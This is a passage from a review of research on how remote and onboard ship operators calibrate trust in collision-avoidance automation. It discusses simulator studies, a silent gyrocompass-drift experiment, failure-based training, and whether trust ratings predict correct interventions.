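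Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about remote operators. Of the 39 participants, 28 came from a pool of undergraduates, and only two reported any boating experience. Besides differing in immersion, the displays had different camera controls (keys, a joystick or the participant's own head), and a white test patch on the curved screen was only about a seventh as bright as on the television. Participants took more than twice as long to accept a prompt with the headset as with either of the other displays, which would be a drawback in a centre that relies on alerts.

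### Advice that agrees with the navigator

In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared navigation with and without suggested manoeuvres on the screen. Their 19 Swedish participants included seven fourth-year students, four teachers, three working officers and two pilots. They acted as officers in charge of crewed ships on simulated bridges, not in a remote operation centre, and the software never steered for them.

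Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system from the equipment maker Wärtsilä, suggests changes of course or speed. It also lets the navigator see on the chart how the situation would develop if all other ships held their course and speed. Three participants at a time steered three ships through the same traffic, in scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without. Each group then had an interview of about an hour. Aylward and colleagues report no trust ratings and no scores for the manoeuvres, so the results are the navigators' own accounts.

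Those accounts suggest that timing matters. When a suggestion clashed with their own plan early in a scenario, participants generally criticised AIM strongly and soon disregarded it, and some called it potentially dangerous. When the early suggestions matched their plans, they seemed to tolerate later clashes. This fits Poornikoo and colleagues' prediction that early faults do more damage, but is harder to reconcile with Guo and Yang's model, in which the order of successes and failures makes no difference in the end. A navigator who stops looking at AIM after the first clash also misses any later good advice that could restore trust.

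However, a suggestion that clashes with the navigator's plan may be the better one, and a suggestion that agrees may share the navigator's mistake. In scenario 5 in Storfjorden, five of seven participants overrode a sound plan from the system. If trust depends on agreement, these participants would have lost trust in a system that was right. Their trust would then be only as well calibrated as their own reading of the traffic, and the advice would not help them when they misread it.

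AIM and the navigators agreed most of the time, and the encounters were simple, with three ships, calm weather and good visibility, so the interviews provide little evidence about harder cases. No participant began with a negative attitude to automated decision support, and people interviewed together may echo one another. Several called AIM a "black box" that they would hesitate to trust, and they wanted to know how it arrived at its suggestions. They also recognised that more information could overload them.

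### Explanations that favour the proposal

A newer experiment gave navigators the reasons that AIM's users had asked for. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive explanations, which give the system's reasons for choosing one manoeuvre instead of another. The display showed the proposed track beside the original route and an alternative, such as a turn the other way, with a short text explaining why the proposal was better.

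The method for choosing that text matters for calibration. The planning software gives every possible track a penalty for each of several objectives, including collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs and staying close to the planned course and speed, and proposes the track with the lowest total. The explanation gives the objective on which the proposed track has the largest advantage over the alternative.

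For example, with invented costs, the proposal might score 2 for collision risk and 5 for deviation from the route, a total of 7. The alternative might score 6 and 3, a total of 9. The explanation would include the proposal's lower collision risk but omit its longer detour, because the software uses only the objectives on which the proposal does better. The explanation therefore always favours the proposal. If the system had placed another ship in the wrong position, the costs would be wrong, but the operator would still see an argument for the plan. Such explanations could raise trust in good and poor plans alike, as display A does.

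The experiment could not test this, because the software had perfect knowledge of the other ships and Jose and colleagues deliberately included no poor proposals. Four experienced mariners with senior deck-officer certificates each watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined each proposal. They accepted 12 of the 16. Three of the four refusals came in one encounter with two oncoming ships, where the mariners who refused wanted to talk to the other ships and then make a manoeuvre that breaks one of the COLREGs.

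No independent panel judged the proposals, so it is unknown whether the refusals were right. Every participant had the explanations in every encounter, so the study could not measure how they affected decisions to accept or decline. The mariners rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system but were unsure whether they gave enough information for a decision. Jose and colleagues add that novelty may partly explain the favourable ratings.

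Christensen and colleagues' work shows another way an explanation can mislead. They used vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in text, to choose a cautious manoeuvre when a vessel meets something unfamiliar, such as a fire or a diver's flag. Across 40 harbour scenes, the best average score for recognising the situation and its implications was 0.87 out of 1, but even the model that chose manoeuvres best picked one that human raters found acceptable in only 68 per cent of scenes. Newer models may do better. An operator who rightly believes an accurate description of the scene may also trust an unsuitable manoeuvre shown beside it.

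Christensen and colleagues also ran five trials in which operators at a shore workstation supervised a real vessel, saw the model's choice and reasoning, and then took over with a joystick. The operators preferred short text and wanted warnings in the camera picture instead of on a separate map. They also wanted a permanent sign of who was in control. Knowing when the system had last detected the hazard would have increased their confidence. It could also help calibration, because an old detection is a reason to trust the plan less. But Christensen and colleagues collected only comments, from a single scenario, and did not compare good manoeuvres with poor ones.

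### Which experiments could show better calibration

| Study | Participants | Displays compared | Measure of trust | Poor plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues (2023) | 7 senior students | one | one rating after all eight plans | four of eight |
| van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) | 34 navigators | four | none | none described |
| Gregor | 39 people, mostly students | three | rating every two minutes | none described |
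| Aylward and colleagues | 19 navigators | with and without advice | interviews | clashing advice, not scored |
| Jose and colleagues | 4 senior officers | one | none, but accepted or declined each plan | none planted |

Only Madsen and colleagues' 2023 experiment included plans that were known to be poor, and it used a single display. The other studies could show whether a display raised trust or understanding, but not whether it raised trust more when the system was right than when it was wrong.

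*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reports an experiment with uncrewed vehicles that had the combination these studies lack. A software agent recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission, and participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The experiment measured both trust and performance. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions. A maritime equivalent could be a fishing boat that the operator hears about on the radio but the ship's sensors have not detected.

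Such a test would not need many more people than earlier experiments. Suppose each navigator rates eight plans on each of two displays, four good and four poor, and ratings scatter with a standard deviation of 20, as in the invented example. The change in the gap for one person then also has a standard deviation of 20. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that widens by 10 points, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the standard formula gives

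participants ≈ 7.85 × (20 / 10)² ≈ 31

That is about 31 people with 16 plans each, close to the 34 navigators and 16 situations in van de Merwe and colleagues' experiment. The number would rise if the display helped some navigators much more than others. If the participants also had to accept or override each plan, the same runs would show whether a wider gap in trust led to better decisions.

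## Noticing a fault that the system does not report

A better display helps an operator judge a plan only if the data behind it are correct. When a sensor goes wrong and the system does not report it, the plan, the explanation and the picture of the traffic can all look normal, so the operator has to notice the fault from other signs. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 after its satellite positioning lost its signal, and the investigating board concluded that the watch officers had missed repeated signs of trouble. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, contrast that conclusion with research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly and tend to rely on warnings instead of checking for themselves.

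In *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, a doctoral thesis at Newcastle University, Chan (2024) tested how well seafarers notice a fault that the system does not report. In two studies, with 50 and 60 participants, each person kept watch alone on a simulated ship's bridge, not in a remote operation centre. They had paperwork to do while the ship was on autopilot, which holds a set course but does not avoid other ships.

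### A drifting gyrocompass

The fault was in the gyrocompass, the instrument that supplies the ship's heading to the autopilot, the heading display and the radar. If the compass develops an error, then

displayed heading = true heading + compass error

The autopilot steers so that the displayed heading matches the ordered one. The ship therefore ends up on

true heading = ordered heading − compass error

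If the compass error grows by one degree a minute, the autopilot turns the ship one degree a minute in the opposite direction, and the display keeps showing the ordered heading. An officer who doubts the autopilot and checks the display will find nothing wrong, because both use the same faulty compass.

Other signs revealed the turn. The magnetic compass worked independently and clicked as the ship turned. The bridge also had a second gyrocompass, which participants could switch to. The clouds moved across the window, and the electronic chart showed the ship leaving its track.

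Other ships also shift on the radar display. A radar measures the direction of another ship relative to the bow, and the display adds the ship's heading to get a compass bearing. If the heading is 10 degrees out, so is every bearing, and a ship five nautical miles away appears almost 0.9 nautical miles from its true position. While the error grows by a degree a minute, a ship on a steady bearing appears to change bearing at the same rate. A steady compass bearing, the classic warning sign of a collision, could therefore vanish from the display. Collision-avoidance software that relied on the same compass could make the same mistake.

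An operator ashore would probably have fewer clues than Chan's participants, because they would not hear a magnetic compass clicking beside them and might not see the sky. Their ability to notice the drift would depend on whether the ship also sent the reading from its second compass.

### Two faults, two detection rates

In the first study, participants ranging from new cadets to second officers each did three 20-minute exercises in an order of their choice. In one exercise, the ship stayed on course while engineers tested the fire alarms, which sounded every 90 seconds. In another, set at night, the rudder moved 7.5 degrees to starboard and stuck there. The third contained the gyro drift. Quizzes and forms stood in for the paperwork of a normal watch, and Chan timed people's reactions using cameras and microphones.

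Of the 50 participants, 45 reacted to the rudder fault, 26 of them before an alarm warned that the ship was off track. Only 15 reacted to the gyro drift, 8 of them before the alarm. Half of the second and third officers missed it.

Chan attributes the difference to automation bias, with people trusting the autopilot and so not noticing that it had gone wrong. This may be part of the explanation, but the rudder fault was also easier to see than the gyro drift. The rudder fault put the ship on a heading that the radar displayed correctly, although the turn indicator froze for several minutes. During the gyro drift, the radar and the heading display still showed the ordered course. Someone who checked those two instruments every few minutes would have noticed the first fault and missed the second, however much they trusted the autopilot. According to Chan, most participants did look briefly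 at the radar to confirm that all was well, but the gyro drift had affected the radar too.

The alarm also helped much less with the gyro drift. Of the 24 people who had not reacted to the rudder fault before the alarm, 19 did so afterwards, compared with 7 of 42 for the gyro drift. An officer who hears an off-track alarm but sees the ship apparently on course may well conclude that the alarm is false. False or trivial alarms are common at sea. In interviews for the same thesis, maritime professionals said that the bridge is rarely silent, that many alarms need little or no action, and that officers come to dismiss the familiar ones.

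Those who did react tended to steer the ship back by hand and then return control to the autopilot, which was still following the faulty compass. Only six of the 50 completed the sequence of actions that Chan considers correct.

### The second study

Chan lengthened the exercise to 30 minutes for the second study because some people in the first had begun to suspect a fault only near the end. The second study used a very large container ship heading due west. All 60 participants were men. Half were qualified officers, and the other half were cadets and officer candidates with at least a year at sea.

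The table compares the two gyro exercises. The distances off track are estimates from the ship's speed and the rate of drift, assuming nobody changed course.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 60 |
| Speed (knots) | 14 | 18 |
| Drift (degrees per minute) | 3, up to 20 degrees | 1 |
| Alarm (minutes after the fault began) | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| End of exercise (minutes after the fault began) | 11 | 17.5 |
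| Heading error at the alarm (degrees) | 20 | 12.5 |
| Distance off track at the alarm (nautical miles) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Noticed before the alarm | 8 (16%) | 9 (15%) |
| Noticed after the alarm | 7 (14%) | 9 (15%) |
| Never noticed | 35 (70%) | 42 (70%) |

The participants in the second study had more time, but the ship turned only a third as fast and its heading error never reached the 20 degrees of the first study, so they did not have clearer evidence. The matching 70 per cent therefore does not show that extra time is useless.

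The alarm may also have sounded earlier than a real one would. Chan writes that it would sound when the ship was one nautical mile off track, but by the estimates above, the second ship would have taken almost 20 minutes to drift that far, and the exercise would have ended first. The experimenters therefore seem to have triggered the alarm sooner. Other alarms sounded every five minutes to make the bridge realistic, and the off-track alarm came at 25 minutes, on the same schedule, so some participants may have taken it for another routine noise.

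The autopilot and the paperwork may each have made the fault harder to notice. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023) had people steer a simulated coastal vessel in the Baltic by hand or with an autopilot, under low or high workload. The autopilot and the high workload each reduced situation awareness, and the two effects added up. Everyone in Chan's studies had both an autopilot and paperwork, so the results cannot separate the two effects. In Chan's second study, the amount of paperwork people completed had no clear connection with whether they noticed the fault.

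### A five-minute video about complacency

Before the second exercise, each participant watched one of two five-minute videos. The video Chan calls behavioural training explained situation awareness, automation bias (the tendency to favour a system's output over one's own judgement) and complacency (poorer detection of faults when a machine is in control). The technical training video described the autopilot, the electronic chart and the radar, and how autonomous ships might use them. Chan balanced the two groups by rank.

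Fifteen of the 30 people who had watched the complacency video noticed the fault, compared with three of the 30 who had watched the equipment video. The gap is 40 percentage points. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, by the usual normal approximation, is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 30) = 0.40 ± 0.21

or roughly 19 to 61 points. The groups are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

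Chan and three colleagues later published the study as *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025). Both accounts give percentages for the different ranks that fit together in only one way, provided that two of them are in swapped order:

| | Complacency video | Equipment video |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers | 10 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Unqualified | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

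Chan concludes that the video mattered more than rank, partly because unqualified people with the complacency video did no worse than qualified officers with the equipment video (5 of 15 against 3 of 15). That comparison is far too small to support the conclusion. Over all 60 people, the gap was 40 percentage points between the videos and 27 between the ranks (13 of 30 against 5 of 30), but the study is too small to show which matters more.

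The larger uncertainty is what the complacency video did. It told people that seafarers tend to trust machines too much and miss their faults, just before they took over a watch from a machine. They may have guessed that a fault was coming, in which case the video worked as a warning about this exercise rather than as lasting training. The 2025 article acknowledges that the material was still fresh in people's minds and proposes testing them again after an hour, a day or a week.

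The equipment video may also have made its viewers worse at noticing the fault. According to the transcript in the thesis, viewers were told that the radar "consistently and accurately" reports the ship's location, a few minutes before they used a radar with the wrong heading. Every group watched a video, so the 40-point gap could combine a benefit from one video with harm from the other. In the first study, which had no videos, half of the second and third officers noticed the drift. That is between the 67 per cent and 20 per cent of qualified officers who noticed it in the second study, but the drift in the first study was three times as fast.

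Every participant in the second study also encountered the fault, so the study measured sensitivity but not specificity. Chan counted participants as having recognised the fault if they called the captain about it. Without runs in which the compass worked, the study cannot show whether the video made people better at spotting a faulty compass or only more willing to call.

Unneeded suspicion does less harm here than in the fjord experiment by Madsen and colleagues, where two unneeded overrides ended in close-quarters situations. Comparing two compasses takes seconds and leaves the ship on its course. In the second study, someone who compared them every ten minutes would have found the drift before the ship was 0.3 nautical miles off track. A computer could compare them continuously and alert the operator when they disagree, so the fault would no longer go unreported.

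### Noticing the fault and correcting it

Of the 18 people who noticed the fault, only three went on to do everything that Chan counts as a correct diagnosis. The sequence was to call the captain, switch the autopilot to the second gyrocompass, and ask the engineers to test the steering gear. The steps narrowed as follows:

| | Complacency video (30 people) | Equipment video (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
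| Called the captain | 15 | 3 |
| Also switched to the second compass | 5 | 3 |
| Also asked for steering-gear tests | 2 | 1 |

Requiring the last step, testing the steering gear, is strict. The test helps to rule out another cause, but switching to the second compass already fixes the problem. If switching is enough, eight people dealt with the fault, five after the complacency video and three after the equipment video. A difference of two people in 60 could easily be chance. The complacency video led 12 more people to notice that something was wrong, but there is little evidence that it helped them fix it.

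This is unsurprising, since neither video explained how a gyrocompass fails. Chan points out that in a real watch, a captain who had been called would probably find the cause later. A remote operator would need someone equivalent to call, such as a colleague or an engineer. Three more people called no one but wrote in the logbook that something was wrong, which could help the next officer. An operator supervising three ships might also benefit from a short checklist for when a ship seems to be in the wrong place, starting with comparing the compasses.

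### Trust ratings after the fault

After the second exercise, participants filled in a survey about their awareness of the situation, their workload and their trust in automation. The trust section had six statements, which they rated from 1 to 7. Higher scores favoured automation.

People who noticed the fault and people who missed it differed significantly on two statements. Those who missed it agreed more that they trust automated systems they have been trained to use, as one would expect if overtrust had made them miss it. But those who noticed it agreed more that they would be more likely to trust the ship's automated system if they were tired. The survey's scoring treats that answer as a sign of more trust in automation, so the two results contradict each other. Chan suspects that the wording confused people.

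The second statement may not measure trust. Agreeing with it means admitting a human weakness, and people who have just found a fault or watched a video about complacency may be more willing to do that. Fifteen of the 18 people who noticed the fault had watched that video, compared with 15 of the 42 who missed it. But Chan found no significant difference on either statement when comparing the groups by video and rank, so the video is at most a partial explanation.

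Because trust was rated only at the end, even a clear result would not have shown how much people trusted the autopilot before it failed. Suppose everyone began the exercise with a trust of 5 out of 7. Those who noticed the fault saw the autopilot take the ship off course, and their trust fell to 4. Those who missed it thought the half-hour was uneventful, and their trust stayed at 5. The survey would show higher trust among those who missed the fault, although trust had not affected who noticed it. The same ratings could come from a group in which some people started at 5 and others at 4, and the more trusting ones missed the fault because they looked at the instruments less.

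The survey may also have changed the answers. One question in the awareness section asked participants whether they had recognised any faults, which could make those who had not noticed any suspect that they had missed one. The first statement was about systems that people had been trained to use. Participants might have counted this autopilot among them, or thought of their years of good experience with other systems.

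To learn whether trust affects who misses a fault, an experimenter would have to ask people how much they trust this particular autopilot before the fault begins, and ideally some time before, so that the question does not put them on guard. The first study had the same weakness. Its trust questionnaire was a separate station in the experiment, and Chan acknowledges that the simulator exercises may have influenced the answers.

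The two groups also scored similarly on the other parts of the second survey. People who had missed the fault scored slightly higher on the awareness questions, but not significantly so, and workload ratings were nearly the same. Evidently, people can report the ship's speed and the position of nearby traffic and still miss a faulty compass. The accounts differ on which video group scored better on the awareness questions about other ships. The thesis reports higher scores for the equipment group and the 2025 article for the complacency group, but neither difference was significant.

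### Practising with failures

Chan's result seems to contradict the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Both findings can hold if the video mainly put people on guard for the next half-hour. Half of the group that watched it still missed the fault.

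Another approach is to let trainees experience the system's failures instead of describing the failures to them. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid warns the operator when something breaks, gives a diagnosis and proposes a repair. The operator can check the aid by calling up readings from the tanks and valves.

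Psychologists call it an omission error when an operator misses a fault that the aid did not report, and a commission error when the operator acts on a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Missing Chan's gyro drift is an omission error, and letting a poor manoeuvre go ahead, as some participants did in the fjord experiment, is close to a commission error.

The group's first experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, concerned wrong diagnoses. All participants heard that the aid might fail, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. In the test, those participants checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but they did not check the system any more often when the aid reported no fault.

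Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite kind of failure. They analysed results from 23 engineering students who had spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. The next session began with training on the aid, and the experimenters warned everyone that it could fail. For about half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout the training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and these students learned afterwards from the experimenters which faults they had overlooked.

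The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no warning of the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

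The first unreported fault in the experiment is the closest parallel to the first silent fault a remote operator would face. Four in five people who had only received a warning were unprepared for it, compared with about one in five of those who had experienced two failures in training. Each group had about a dozen people, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the difference was statistically significant.

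By the second unreported fault, the students who had only been warned had caught up with those who had been trained. Experiencing one failure had taught them about as much as the training taught the others. On a ship, that first failure could be a grounding, so it is much better for operators to experience it in a simulator.

Exposure to missed faults did not help the students spot the wrong diagnosis. About 74 per cent of them ordered the wrong repair, in almost equal numbers in the two groups. Before the last fault, both groups had checked on average about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The students who spotted the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 per cent, and those who acted on it had checked 49 per cent. But one in five of those who acted on it had called up every reading needed to prove the aid wrong.

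Bahner and colleagues infer that people judge the functions of an aid separately, and that a failure in one does not make them doubt the whole aid. By contrast, one of Lynch's interviewees began to doubt all the navigation information after one receiver failed. That operator had no experimenter to explain which part had failed.

Trainees at a remote operation centre should therefore meet each kind of failure. Someone who has practised only with vessels that the sensors missed may still accept a poor route around a vessel that the sensors found. A training programme could include a silent compass fault, an undetected fishing boat and a proposed turn that looks plausible but is wrong. It should also include many encounters in which everything works, because trainees who meet a failure in every session could learn to override good manoeuvres. Bahner and colleagues did not measure this effect.

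Students who watch a life-support system for an afternoon differ greatly from seafarers who watch ships for months, and the students were tested in the same session as their training. A maritime version could divide seafarers into three groups, given no special training, a video or practice with failures, and test them a week later in runs with and without a fault. If 30 per cent of people notice the fault without training and 60 per cent notice it with training, each group would need about 40 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

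### A planned European experiment

An EU-funded postdoctoral fellowship, with a host institution in Espoo, Finland, plans to test both a failure and a training module in a ship simulator. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the study has three phases:

1. Participants navigate by hand, which gives a baseline for their skill.
2. They supervise an autonomous transit in which the system makes a deliberately flawed decision.
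3. Some of them receive training in trust calibration.

The participants will be ship's officers and people with technical training but no maritime background. Comparing the two groups could help show whether remote operators need experience at sea, which companies have to decide when they recruit. The simulator is again a ship's bridge, and the project concerns ships that still have seafarers aboard.

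The planned results include a "Trust Calibration Operating Procedure" that would define when and how to intervene. It is modelled on the night orders in which a captain tells the officers of the watch when to call. The project also aims to use the data to derive thresholds for overriding the system. But such thresholds depend on how much harm a collision or an unneeded override does in reality, which a simulator cannot show.

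The effect of the training will also be hard to measure, because the training comes after the flawed transit and the project description mentions no later transit in which trained and untrained participants could be compared. If the researchers add one, all participants will already have experienced a failure, which may by itself make them more alert, as it did in Berlin. The researchers would also need transits without a flaw to find out whether training leads people to override a system that is working properly.

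The fellowship comes from a 2025 call for proposals. Its CORDIS entry listed no start date in July 2026, and no results had appeared by early December 2026.

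## Whether trust ratings predict correct interventions

None of the ship experiments can show whether a trust rating predicts what an operator will do next. The seafarers in Song and colleagues' study could not take control, those in Chan's study gave their ratings after the fault, and the seven navigators in Madsen and colleagues' study rated their understanding once for all eight plans. Researchers have come closer to answering this question with drones, aircraft and laboratory tasks.

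People who report more trust in the automation might intervene less often. Trust ratings might also predict whether people intervene in the right cases, taking over from poor plans and leaving good ones alone. To spot overreliance from ratings, a remote operation centre would need them to predict correct interventions, but most research covers only how often people use the automation.

### Trust and how often people use automation

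Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust ratings and dependence, meaning how often people use automation or follow its advice. On average, people who reported more trust were only slightly more likely to depend on it.

The first author's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), contains a version of the review and lists the 25 individual correlations, which come from ten studies, range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so an average of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in dependence.

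The highest correlation comes from a study of only six people, which also produced a correlation of −0.16. The 15 correlations based on at least 58 people range from −0.22 to 0.45. The average is rough, because some groups contribute several correlations and one study contributes six of the 25. But weighting each correlation by its number of participants gives almost the same average, about 0.16.

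Trust seems more closely linked to monitoring than to intervention. In the two studies that tracked eye movements, which had only 35 and six participants, people who reported more trust looked at the automation less (average correlation −0.31). If the pattern holds for ships, a trust rating may better predict how closely an operator is watching than whether the operator will take over.

Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A shipping company that judged a software update by its operators' ratings would therefore overestimate the change in their behaviour.

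*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. An automated aid then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other.

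The 80 people in the analysis rated their trust every ten trials, and their ratings hardly changed in either group, but their behaviour did. The share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials when the aid was improving and fell by about 3 when it was getting worse, a small response to a change of 10 points in accuracy per block. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance.

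*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports an experiment in which 17 US Army aviators did four simulated flight tasks at once. Automation was available for each task and was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the trial. The aviators rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each five-minute trial. Neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they accepted prompts to use it.

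Ratings predict behaviour better when people give them during the task. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, asked 28 people to direct four or eight simulated drones to tornado survivors. The software proposed routes, alternating between good and poor proposals in three-minute blocks without announcing the change. Participants could accept a proposal, check it on the map or reject it, and could update their trust rating at any time. Trusting behaviour, such as accepting a route, was more common when the current rating was high.

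Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used the same kind of rating in a fighter-jet simulator, where 28 people, half of them military pilots, directed four uncrewed aircraft. They conclude that the rating remained a useful indicator of trust.

These results are consistent with the low average in the review. Most of the review's correlations compare different people, and people use rating scales differently, as the large personal offsets in Song and colleagues' experiment suggest. A live rating also captures changes within one person from minute to minute. A drop from an operator's usual 80 to 50 is probably more informative than a difference between one operator's 80 and another's 50.

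### Fewer interventions, no better aimed

A rating that perfectly predicted how often people intervene could still fail to predict whether they are right to. Suppose, in an invented example, that four operators each judge ten good and ten poor plans.

| Operator | Trust rating | Interventions in 10 poor plans | Interventions in 10 good plans | Correct decisions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
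| B | 50 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 70 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| D | 90 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

The more trusting operators intervene less, and the correlation between trust and the number of interventions is exactly −1. But all four operators make 12 correct decisions. Their ratings reflect how readily they take over, while their ability to tell good plans from poor ones depends on other things, such as how well they read the traffic.

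Operator D would appear much more accurate at sea. If only one plan in a hundred were poor and the operators kept the same habits, D would be right 89 per cent of the time and A only 31 per cent. Trust would then correlate strongly with accuracy, but only because the software would usually be right, and D would still miss seven in ten of the poor plans.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions, based on the vehicles' speed, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the adviser had reached its recommendation.

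With the fuller display, the students reported more trust and accepted correct advice more often, but they did not reject wrong advice more often. In the terms used for ship operators, specificity rose and sensitivity stayed the same. This was an improvement, but the higher trust ratings did not mean that the students caught more errors.

About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90 or 60 per cent. When the adviser was somewhat confident, they rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice, and were no better at telling the two apart. The "somewhat" label made them more cautious, much as operators B and A are more cautious than C and D.

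Better calibrated ratings may not lead to better decisions. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that classified vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could check the drones' photographs or accept the classifications unchecked. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time.

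Students who knew each drone's accuracy and received feedback gave the unreliable drone lower ratings than the others. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had better resolution. Yet they identified targets only slightly more accurately than students without that information, and Shaw concludes that the better-matched trust did not improve performance. The students knew which drone to doubt, but not which of its classifications were wrong. A remote operator who rightly distrusts one ship's software likewise has to judge which of its plans are wrong.

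### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Operators' self-confidence is the best-established reason that trust ratings can fail to predict interventions, as in Lee and Moray's 1994 experiment with a pasteurisation plant. An operator who rates their trust in the software at 70 and their confidence in their own steering at 85 may take over, while one who rates them at 50 and 30 leaves the software in charge. From trust alone, one would expect the opposite.

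In Patton's experiments, which used a warehouse task and two tasks in which participants had to detect hostile ships, people's use of automation was related to the difference between their trust and their self-confidence. This difference predicts whether people will take over, but not whether taking over is the right decision. In Storfjorden, the navigators whose unnecessary overrides ended in close-quarters situations believed they had acted adequately.

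Workload can change behaviour without changing trust. In Ranes and colleagues' study, aviators rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they accepted a prompt to use the automation and 15.9 when they did not. They also chose to switch the automation on more often for managing resources (59 of 68 cases) than for communications (25 of 68).

Responsibility can raise the number of interventions. In another of Shaw's experiments, 30 people defended an airspace alongside an autonomous partner, each looking after their own zone. Each person started with 50 dollars and stood to lose either 10 or 40 if they performed badly. Those who could lose 40 stepped into the partner's zone more often but did not score significantly higher.

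Shaw interprets the extra interventions as lower trust, but the participants might have trusted the partner just as much and been less willing to accept the consequences of its mistakes. Under the decision rule from the crossing example, an operator who expects a larger loss from a collision should intervene at a lower probability of failure. A master who is legally responsible for the ship may therefore override a plan they would rate at 80. Financial penalties for overrides, like those in the Norwegian ferry contract, give operators a reason to intervene less.

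People may also rate automation in general instead of the case in front of them. *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38 drone operators, in which their general inclination to trust automation predicted how trustworthy they considered their drones. Operators with at least 100 hours flying crewed aircraft gave lower ratings. The survey did not measure behaviour, so it cannot show which operators' ratings were right. But if a rating mostly expresses a lasting attitude, it will not change much between a good plan and a poor one.

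Experience with one machine can affect trust in another. Shaw's students who did not know the drones' accuracy rated all four about equally, although only one was unreliable. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, also found that one unreliable drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. An operator supervising three ships could therefore give one ship a low rating because another was unreliable.

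Different kinds of error can produce similar trust ratings but opposite behaviour. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people in a simulated drone task a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to missing hazards or to giving false alarms. Both faults reduced trust by a similar amount, but people followed the miss-prone aid's alerts more readily and were more willing to do nothing when the aid prone to false alarms was silent.

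As with Chung and Yang's detector, one rating cannot measure both trust in alerts and trust in silence. An operator who rates their trust at 40 out of 100 may tend to ignore alerts or to check constantly when there are none, so it would help to ask about the two kinds of trust separately.

Trust may also have changed by the time people fill in a questionnaire, as in Chan's studies. Hartzler and colleagues add that questionnaires tend to measure beliefs about how trustworthy a system is, while behaviour also depends on the risk people perceive at that moment.

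### What small samples can show

The US Army tried to create different levels of trust among its drone operators. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022), 22 operators searched for a target in a one-hour simulated mission. An aid alerted them to possible enemy vehicles, and they had to check whether each one was there. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for 11 operators and 70 per cent for the other 11.

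Two trust questionnaires after the mission showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.77 and p = 0.82). Wilson and colleagues also recorded how often the operators used the aid, which could have been compared with the ratings, but they report no result for it.

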